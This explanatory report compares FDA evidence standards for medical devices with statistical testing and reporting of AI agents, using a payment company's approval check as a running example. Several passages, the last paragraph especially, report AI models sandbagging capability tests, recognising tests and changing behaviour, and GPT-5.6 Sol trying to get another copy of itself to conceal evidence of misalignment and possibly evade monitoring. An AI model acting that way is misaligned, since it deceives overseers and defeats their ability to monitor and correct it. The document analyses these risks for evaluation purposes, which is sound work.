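The payment company's 500 clean runs give about the same upper bound as the six-month group, if the runs are independent. Samples of this size can easily miss rare harm. If a drug causes a fatal reaction in 1 of 10,000 patients, a programme with 1,500 patients has an 86% chance of missing it, and the drug could kill about 100 people once a million have taken it. The guideline calls for more patients when there is a specific reason to expect a dangerous reaction, and regulators watch for other rare reactions after approval.

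### The evidence behind approved devices

The FDA's flexible standard has often led to small studies. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* (Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim, 2012) describes a review by Dhruva and colleagues of 123 studies used to support the approval of 78 cardiovascular devices. The FDA approved the devices between 2000 and 2007 through premarket approval, its strictest route. The studies had 308 patients on average, and only 27% were randomised. About two thirds of the applications relied on a single study.

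If none of 308 patients has a particular complication, the upper bound on its rate is about 1%. Of the studies' 213 primary endpoints, 88% were surrogates, which are indirect measures such as whether doctors had to treat the same stretch of artery again, rather than final outcomes such as death. An agent developer uses a surrogate when it measures how many payments the check flags instead of how much money customers lose.

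Some studies also left the patients most likely to have problems out of their analysis. Kramer and colleagues report that 20 of the 123 studies enrolled "training" patients, the first people on whom a doctor or hospital tried the device. All 20 studies excluded these patients from the effectiveness analysis, and 19 also excluded them from the safety analysis. The payment company would introduce a similar bias if it discarded data from its customers' first month with the agent, when their lists of suppliers are still incomplete.

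More recent approvals rely heavily on comparisons with the past. Mooghali, Dhruva and colleagues (2025), in *Nonconcurrent Control Use in FDA Approval of High-Risk Medical Devices*, examined 88 high-risk therapeutic devices that the FDA approved from 2019 to 2023. For 52 of them (59%), at least one main analysis used something other than a control group treated at the same time:

- Historical controls are patients from earlier studies.
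- Objective performance criteria are numerical targets based on earlier trials or registries, like those for heart valves.
- Performance goals are also fixed numerical targets, but the data behind them are usually weaker.

Of the 79 analyses, 63 used performance goals, none of which the FDA had previously established. The 52 devices had a median of 191 patients each. If none of 191 patients has a given complication, the upper bound on its rate is 1.6%.

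Of the 79 analyses, 78 met their endpoint, partly because the sample contains only approved devices. Readers can't tell from this pass rate whether the goals were demanding. The FDA's public summaries explained the lack of a concurrent control group for only 3 of the 79. In one of those 3, the device had first missed its endpoint against a concurrent control group, and the manufacturer's data were then compared with a performance goal. Picking a new comparison after failing the planned one makes an ineffective product much more likely to pass.

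Fraser and colleagues note that the FDA ranks studies with one group of patients and a fixed goal lowest among study designs. Such studies are sometimes justified because a fake operation would be hard to defend ethically or because a disease is too rare for a large trial. Neither reason applies to most agents. The payment company, for example, can run its agent without the check as often as it likes in a simulation, so it has little excuse for relying on a fixed goal alone when it claims that the check reduces failures.

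### AI-enabled devices

The FDA also clears devices that use AI, most of which help doctors read medical images. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the public summaries of 691 devices cleared up to July 2023, nearly all through the 510(k) route. Only 323 summaries (47%) disclosed a sample size. Among these, the median sample size was 300, and the middle half ranged from 135 to 700. Only six devices had data from randomised trials.

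A sample of 300 scans can measure missed diagnoses less precisely than its size suggests. Suppose 60 of the scans show a disease and the device detects it in 57. Its measured sensitivity is 95%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 99%, because the other 240 scans provide no information about missed cases. The payment company's check had the same problem, because its 500 runs included only about five dangerous payments.

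Very few of these devices have evidence that patients benefit. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices authorised up to December 2025 to registered trials. Three of those trials measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. The search relied on links in the FDA's summaries, so it would have missed any trial that a summary didn't cite. The true number is probably higher, but would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion.

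### Do poorly tested devices fail more often?

If clinical testing catches dangerous faults, devices without it should be recalled more often. Two studies have tested for this pattern, and their estimates differ noticeably.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices with the FDA's recall database. Sixty had been recalled at least once, and 43% of the recall events came within a year of clearance. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for the type of manufacturer, the medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020. If 3% of devices with reported validation were recalled, this odds ratio would mean that about 8% of those without it were recalled.

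Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices, of which 43 had been recalled. Manufacturers recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. These unadjusted figures look similar to the earlier study's, but most of the difference disappeared when the researchers modelled the time to recall and adjusted for more than 20 other factors.

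| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices recalled | 60 of 950 | 43 of 903 |
| Comparison | No reported validation against some | Missing study information against a reported study |
| Adjusted effect (95% interval) | Odds ratio 2.8 (1.6 to 4.7) | Hazard ratio 1.39 (0.84 to 3.52) |
| Adjusted for hardware | No | Yes |

A hazard ratio of 1.39 means a device has a 39% higher chance of recall at any given time. The interval includes 1, the value for no effect. Ren and colleagues still report an increased risk because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1, a much weaker standard than the usual 95% interval.

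Hardware probably explains part of the gap between the studies. Devices that combine software with hardware had a hazard ratio of 4.45, and manufacturers recalled 12.1% of them, compared with 2.1% of standalone software. The recalled devices that Lin and colleagues list include a scanner with a faulty locking mechanism and a probe whose handle might crack, and no test of the AI would have prevented those recalls. If hardware devices are also less likely to report clinical validation, mechanical faults will look like effects of missing validation in any analysis that ignores hardware.

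However, Ren and colleagues may have adjusted for too much. Their model included the kinds of problems that users and manufacturers reported after release. If poor testing leads to software problems that then lead to recalls, adjusting for those problems hides part of the harm from poor testing. Their statistical method also pulls weak effects towards zero. The true effect could therefore be larger than 1.39, but the data are too sparse to estimate how much larger.

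The two studies drew on the same FDA list and mostly the same devices, so they don't independently confirm each other. Recalls also depend on someone finding the fault. Public companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall in the study by Lee and colleagues, who suggest that investors may push them to launch too early. Another possible reason is that more hospitals use their devices, so more people can notice faults. Clinical testing may prevent some recalls, but this evidence doesn't justify telling an agent developer that testing will cut its failures by two thirds.

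### Duties after approval and plans for updates

After a device goes on sale in the US, its manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either, normally within 30 days, or within five working days when urgent action is needed. The reports go into a public FDA database called MAUDE. Lin and colleagues found 489 reports for the 691 devices in their review, including 30 of injuries and one of a death.

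These numbers can't be turned into failure rates because the database does not record how often doctors used each device. It is still useful for finding new kinds of failure. Ren and colleagues found reports of problems with how people used 31 of the 903 devices, and manufacturers had recalled 12 of the 31. Some of these problems may arise because hospitals use a device in settings unlike those where the manufacturer tested it.

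When a manufacturer applies for premarket approval, U.S. law tells the FDA to consider whether postmarket controls can reduce the data it needs on effectiveness. Accepting less evidence before approval in exchange for monitoring afterwards makes sense if the monitoring will reliably find problems and the manufacturer can correct them. A payment company could argue for the same exchange if it logs every payment and can reverse the bad ones, but not if transfers are final within seconds. Lee and colleagues suggest a stronger version for AI devices, in which clearance would expire unless the manufacturer supplied confirmatory data.

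Software updates are harder to fit into this system, because a manufacturer may need a new FDA review for each significant change. In December 2022, Congress therefore gave the FDA explicit power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. Under the FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, such a plan should describe the planned changes, set out the methods for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Any other significant change still needs a review.

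The payment company could write a plan for retraining its check on new types of invoice. The plan might require 3,000 fresh scenarios without a severe failure, a limit on how many legitimate payments the check blocks, and a way to restore the previous version within minutes. Such a plan would be poorly suited to replacing the agent's underlying language model, because nobody could describe in advance how the agent's behaviour would change.

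Testing many versions makes a wrong pass more likely, so the plan also needs to limit repeated attempts. It could require a stricter test for each attempt, or count the failures of earlier versions that differ only slightly from the current one.

### How far the analogy with AI agents goes

The FDA judges a medical device's safety only for its intended use. An agent's developer can also define an intended use, such as paying invoices under $5,000 from suppliers the customer has already approved. The developer can then test the agent thoroughly within that use and make the software refuse everything else. No single trial could cover the intended use of a general-purpose agent that also books travel and writes code, and good results on invoices would be weak evidence about the other tasks.

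Section 860.7 also requires a well-controlled investigation to use a test device with standardised design and performance, so that all the patients provide evidence about the same design. The payment company can meet this condition by fixing the versions of the model, instructions and tools during a trial. The condition stops holding as soon as a supplier updates the model, whereas an implanted valve keeps the design that the manufacturer tested.

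Patients' outcomes are more independent of one another than the results of simulated runs. Patients treated by the same surgeon may have similar results, but one patient's infection is usually little help in predicting the next patient's. Patients in a trial also come from the population that will use the device, although trials exclude some groups. So 686 patients at 36 sites can be better evidence about real use than 100,000 runs built from 25 invented invoices. A trial of an AI agent comes closest to this standard when it samples real payments from many customers.

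AI agents are much easier to test than medical devices. Klautz and colleagues' trial took about 20 months to enrol its patients, each of whom had open-heart surgery. An agent developer can make thousands of simulated runs in a day without hurting anyone. Device trials use small samples because surgery is expensive and puts patients at risk, so a developer can't justify 300 runs by citing the median AI device's sample of 300. Where extra runs are cheap and the scenarios are varied, a certifier should ask for a far larger sample than the FDA does.

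The analogy with medical devices is weakest when attackers are involved. A heart valve's complication rate may change as surgeons improve or patients get older, but fraudsters deliberately look for ways past a payment system. Once one of them finds an invoice that fools the agent, they can send it to every customer the same afternoon, so a reference rate from last year is a poor guide to next month. Device regulators have faced this problem with devices that connect to the internet. They don't treat a clean clinical trial as proof that a pacemaker is secure, and since 2023 US law has required manufacturers of connected devices to submit plans for finding and fixing security weaknesses.

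The heart-valve rule could work almost unchanged for agents' ordinary mistakes. Suppose an audit found that bookkeepers make a severe error in 1 of 1,000 payments. The limit for the agent would be 2 in 1,000, and the original test would take about 9,600 independent payments. The agent would pass with at most 11 or 12 severe failures. A certifier might well reject the factor of two, since it lets the agent be almost twice as bad as a bookkeeper. Requiring the agent to be no worse than bookkeepers would take more payments, unless the agent were much better than they are. Either version of the test would first require the audit.

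## What AI papers, developers and rules report and require

The FDA can ask a device manufacturer for the data behind a result. People who judge an AI agent usually have only what its developer or an outside researcher chose to publish, which often omits the numbers needed to calculate even a simple confidence interval.

### How often benchmark papers use statistics

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 16.0% of them, about 71 papers, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The other papers gave readers no statistical basis for judging whether a difference between two models could be due to chance.

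The researchers started with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract mentioned both a benchmark and language models. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened these down to 522, and 29 human reviewers picked and annotated the final 445. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers. Their agreement averaged 0.52 across all the questions, which is only moderate on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Even if reviewers overlooked statistical tests in another tenth of the papers, about three quarters would still have had none.

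The survey is a weaker guide to safety testing, because only 8.1% of the benchmarks, or about 36, concerned alignment, and the sample leaves out tests that companies publish without peer review. Its finding that only 17.1% of the benchmarks drew any of their items at random matters just as much for limit claims. Without random sampling, even a correctly calculated interval may not apply to situations outside the test.

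Bukkapatnam and Karuturi examined claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability and found that the studies behind several widely cited ones were underpowered. This doesn't show how common the problem is. The result also depends on the maximum success rate that the researchers took each policy claim to allow. If a model fails all 45 attempts at a dangerous task, its developer can claim a success rate below 7%, but not below 1%. When a policy states only that the model "cannot" do the task, someone has to choose that maximum, and a strict enough choice makes any study look too small.

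### What eight safety benchmarks can detect

Kaur calculated whether eight widely used safety benchmarks are large enough to detect a halving of a 1% harm rate. Their power, meaning their chance of detecting that change, ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, which has 250 prompts, to 59.3% for the 2,100-question version of SafetyBench. All were well below the conventional 80%. Detecting a halving of an 8% harm rate takes only about 430 prompts per model, and half of the benchmarks had enough power to do it.

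These figures come from simulated results, not from running any models. Kaur took only the number of prompts from each benchmark and assumed the harm rates, so the calculation shows what tests of that size could detect. The benchmarks also measure different things. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests meant to reveal models that refuse too much, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Kaur includes both because developers cite all eight benchmarks to support the same kind of claim.

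Kaur's simulation also treats the two models' results as separate samples, although a developer would normally give both models the same prompts. With a correlation of 0.3 between paired results, SafetyBench's power would rise from 59% to about 72%. Prompts written from the same template would lower it again. The percentages are therefore rough, but a benchmark with a few hundred prompts can't detect a halving of a rate this low.

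### What developers disclose

Developers usually release a model with a system card or model card that describes how they tested it. Kaur reviewed nine such disclosures from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Only one result in all nine included the exact numbers of harmful outcomes and trials. None of the disclosures gave enough information about how similar the trials were for a reader to interpret the count.

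Kaur calls this review preliminary and gives no rule for choosing the documents. Even if they were a random sample, finding this information in 0 of 9 would be compatible with up to 28% of all disclosures reporting it. The latest document dates from May 2025, so the review is decent evidence that good reporting was uncommon until then, but it does not cover current system cards.

The table applies the same questions to four published results, the first from an old model card and the others more recent.

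| Published result | Failures and total | Runs per scenario | What a reader can calculate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 model card, harmful answers | 4 of 328 prompts | 5 answers per prompt | An interval for the share of prompts (0.33% to 3.09%), but not for the share of answers |
| Anthropic's auto mode, planted instructions | 0 of 720 attempts | 10 | An upper bound between 0.4% and 4.1%, depending on how similar the runs are |
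| Microsoft's bank agent with a coded rule | 0% on 72 prompts | Not stated | An upper bound of 4.1%, if each prompt ran once |
| Gray Swan's tracker, cheating by GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8%, with no counts | 5 per variant of a scenario | No reliable interval, because the total is missing |

The Claude 2 card also mentions that in one of the four flagged cases, the model went wrong in about half of its sampled answers. This is a useful clue about how failures cluster, and the card could easily have included a count for all four prompts.

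Developers also change their methods between releases. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* notes that Anthropic switched between averaging 5 and 10 trials on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge. This affects the score's precision but not what it measures. OpenAI made a more serious change on AIME, a mathematics test. It had the model answer each question many times and scored the most common answer, using 64 answers per question for o1 and 8 for o3. Using more answers can by itself raise the score, so part of the difference between the models may come from the scoring. A payment company comparing two agents would have the same problem if it let the old agent try each invoice once and the new one retry after an error.

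*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) audited the reporting of about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing, such as the prompt template or maximum answer length. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one organisation had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

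Volunteers compile the repository behind these results from many sources, so some settings may be missing only because nobody copied them over. The disagreement rate also covers only the rare cases with several reports, which probably involve unusually popular models. Whatever the exact percentages, the main finding is that outsiders can rarely check a published score against a second measurement, and that when they can, the two often differ.

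### Proposals for better reports

Reuel and colleagues respond with a tool that uses existing databases to assemble a standard record for each result. It traces a headline score to the exact subset of questions and scoring rule behind it. For instance, GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 "on MATH" refers to the advanced part of a 500-question version of that benchmark. The tool also flags missing settings, shows whether the developer or an outsider ran the test, and warns when two scores aren't comparable. The researchers chose automatic extraction because evaluators have seldom filled in the forms proposed earlier.

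A tool like this can only organise published information. If the payment company tested ten versions of its approval check and published only the best result, a complete record of that result could still mislead readers. Reuel and colleagues therefore leave decisions made before a test to preregistration, in which researchers publicly file their hypothesis and methods before collecting data.

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, argue that AI research venues should require preregistration, larger samples and the publication of negative results. They point to other sciences, such as psychology, where researchers repeated 100 studies and only 36% gave a significant result in the original direction. On average, the effects were half as large as in the original studies. This is good evidence that unregulated reporting exaggerates effects, but it doesn't measure how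 much preregistration would help.

Preregistration is also easier to cheat in AI than in medicine. A drug company can't secretly treat 500 patients before registering a trial, but the payment company could run its whole simulation overnight, see a good result and register its plan the next morning. An outside tester could prevent this by writing new scenarios after the company has registered its plan and frozen the agent.

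Official guidance is still at an early stage. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced AI 800-2, a voluntary draft guide that covers language models and agents. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), the draft asks evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors and to avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers. The statistical models Keller and colleagues describe are one way to calculate those intervals. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened comment on a second draft, which covers measuring how much AI adds to what people can do.

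Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends that evaluators run every task several times, report the worst outcomes and the spread of severity alongside the average, and release transcripts. Repeated runs have a drawback for limit claims, since a fixed budget then covers fewer scenarios. In their own work on a simulated customer-service benchmark, the Princeton researchers used a language model to check each transcript against rules fixed in advance. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, which the final scores would not have revealed.

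Ten governments, including the US, the UK and the EU, have also agreed on advice for outside evaluators. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking statistical power and comparing automatic graders with human judgments on a representative sample. It does not cover testing safeguards, testing agents, testing how models tend to behave, or interpreting results, and a trial of the payment company's approval check involves all four.

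### A short list for claims of reduced failures

Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields for reporting a test in which attackers found nothing. The developer already has the information for most fields, but a few are much harder to fill in, such as how often the same attack would succeed against a model that is actually safe. Ten items cover what a reader most needs to know about a claim that a mechanism reduces failures.

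The table fills them in for the payment company's comparison of 500 runs with its approval check and 500 without, assuming the runs came from 50 scenarios.

| Item | The payment company's entry |
|---|---|
| Failure counted | A payment over $500 that the customer didn't authorise and can't recover, as defined before the test |
| Systems compared | The same agent, model version and instructions, with and without the check |
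| Scenarios | 50, written by the company's engineers, each run 10 times with the check and 10 times without |
| Failures and runs | 5 of 500 without the check, in 4 different scenarios; 0 of 500 with it |
| Size of the reduction | 1 percentage point (95% interval 0.05 to 2.3, if the runs are independent) |
| Upper bound with the check | 0.6% if the runs are independent, 5.8% if each scenario counts as one trial |
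| Grader | Caught 18 of 20 planted failures; people reviewed every run it flagged |
| Harm to legitimate work | The check blocked a legitimate payment in 12 of 500 runs |
| Plan and changes to it | Number of runs fixed in advance; this was the third version of the check tested; no runs excluded |
| Situations left out | Invoices with altered bank details, and attackers who adapt |

These entries weaken the claim considerably. Five failures against none gave a two-sided p-value of 0.06, but that calculation assumed every run was independent. The failures came from only four scenarios, and if the check did nothing, four scenarios would all favour the same arm 12.5% of the time. The company had also tried two earlier versions. If all three versions were useless and each was tested at the 5% level, there would be up to a 14% chance that at least one seemed to work.

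The company could report that it saw no severe failures in 500 simulated runs with the check and five in 500 without it, rather than claim that the check eliminates them. It could add that this is weak evidence of a reduction and that the failure rate in new scenarios could still be several percent.

### Cost, secrecy and false precision

Some parts of a detailed report take much more work than others. Counting failures and listing scenarios adds almost none, since the company has to do both to calculate its headline rate. Planting failures to test the grader and having people review the results takes more. Preregistration can also be a burden. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams recommend it, but they cite research in which scientists said it caused stress and made projects longer. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science treats it as an open question whether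 cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice. A sensible compromise is to match the effort to the claim. A team can skip most of this work if it says only that its check "looked promising in an early test", but not if it asks customers to rely on the check.

The need for secrecy is a better objection to publishing some details. A public list of the invoices that fooled an agent would help fraudsters, and developers could train their next model on published test questions. But an attacker learns very little from a count such as "5 of 500 runs, in 4 scenarios". The company can publish the counts and show the scenarios to an outside evaluator under a confidentiality agreement. Kaur suggests that independent bodies keep private test sets for this purpose.

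An interval like "0.05 to 2.3 percentage points" can make a crude simulation look scientific, because it covers only chance variation between runs, while the choice of scenarios may matter far more. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* points out that the worst behaviour found in a test is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do, so most evaluations tend to underestimate that risk. Reporting only "0%" would look even more precise, so it is better to give the bound under both assumptions, as in the table, and list the untested situations next to it.

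### What AI rules require

In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an appendix to the code requires model evaluations to demonstrate three things:

- Internal validity means that the result is correct for the situations tested. A faulty grader would undermine it.
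- External validity means that the result carries over to real use. A test without any fraudulent invoices would probably lack it.
- Reproducibility means that someone else could repeat the evaluation and get a similar result.

These are the right qualities to ask for, but they don't specify how many runs a developer must make or how low the upper bound must be. One company could claim to meet them with 50 scenarios and another with 5,000.

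US state laws rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. It defines such risks partly by the size of the harm they could contribute to, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law does not specify a sample size or confidence level for showing that a safeguard works, and developers set their own thresholds for when a model is dangerous. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published frameworks and incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028.

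How much an audit can achieve depends partly on what the developer has promised. If the developer's framework commits it only to testing its safeguards thoroughly, an auditor checking compliance might accept 500 runs. If the developer promises a severe failure rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, the auditor can calculate that showing this takes 2,995 independent runs without a severe failure.

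Legislators could write such a number into law, but a company required to show 2,995 clean runs could get them by testing only on the simplest invoices it could find. A useful numerical rule would also have to specify who chooses the scenarios and what counts as a failure. Even such a rule might imply more assurance than current tests can provide, since the *Singapore Consensus* concludes that they are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

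### Safety cases

Even without a required number, a developer can combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case. UK AISI has published a template for one common version, the argument that a system is not capable enough to cause unacceptable harm. The developer presents its capability tests and explains why they are sufficient, for instance by showing that it guarded against models deliberately underperforming on them. UK AISI considers this a good argument for systems with low capabilities, but thinks confidence in it should fall as test results approach the level at which a system could be dangerous.

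*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations can't establish an upper limit on what a model can do. It recommends that safety cases state and justify their assumptions. The payment company couldn't argue that its agent is unable to cause harm anyway, because the agent has to be able to send money. It would have to argue that its safeguards keep the agent under control, using evidence such as a coded rule that blocks unapproved accounts, the simulated trial of the approval check, a limited pilot with real customers and a one-day delay on large transfers.

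A safety case lets critics challenge a particular step instead of arguing about whether the system is safe in general. For example, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists objections to a safety argument about a frontier model and records how serious each one is and whether anyone has answered it. One open objection is that the model might recognise the tests and change its behaviour. Another is that the human scores used for comparison are noisy, and the result of the comparison is reversed on two of the five tasks.

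Another item on the list is that two of the argument's claims rest on the same evaluation method, so they don't support each other independently. The payment company could easily overlook this problem. If 500 clean runs cut the odds of a 1% failure rate twelvefold, another 500 in the same simulation would seem to cut them about 150-fold in total. But if neither set includes an invoice with altered bank details, the second set adds no evidence about that danger. Kaur considers it an open question how to combine the strength of different kinds of evidence in a safety case.

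Some evidence may also become less reassuring as the results improve. OpenAI monitored its own internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol and shared the incidents it found with METR, an independent evaluator. These included the model trying to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR (2026) warned that it could become more worried if such records showed much less misbehavior by future models, because those models might have learned to evade the monitoring. It says ordinary pre-release tests can't settle whether this has happened, because the evaluator needs deep access to the developer's internal systems. A safety case that relies on a falling failure rate therefore also needs evidence that the monitoring still works, for example from planting known failures and checking how many are caught.
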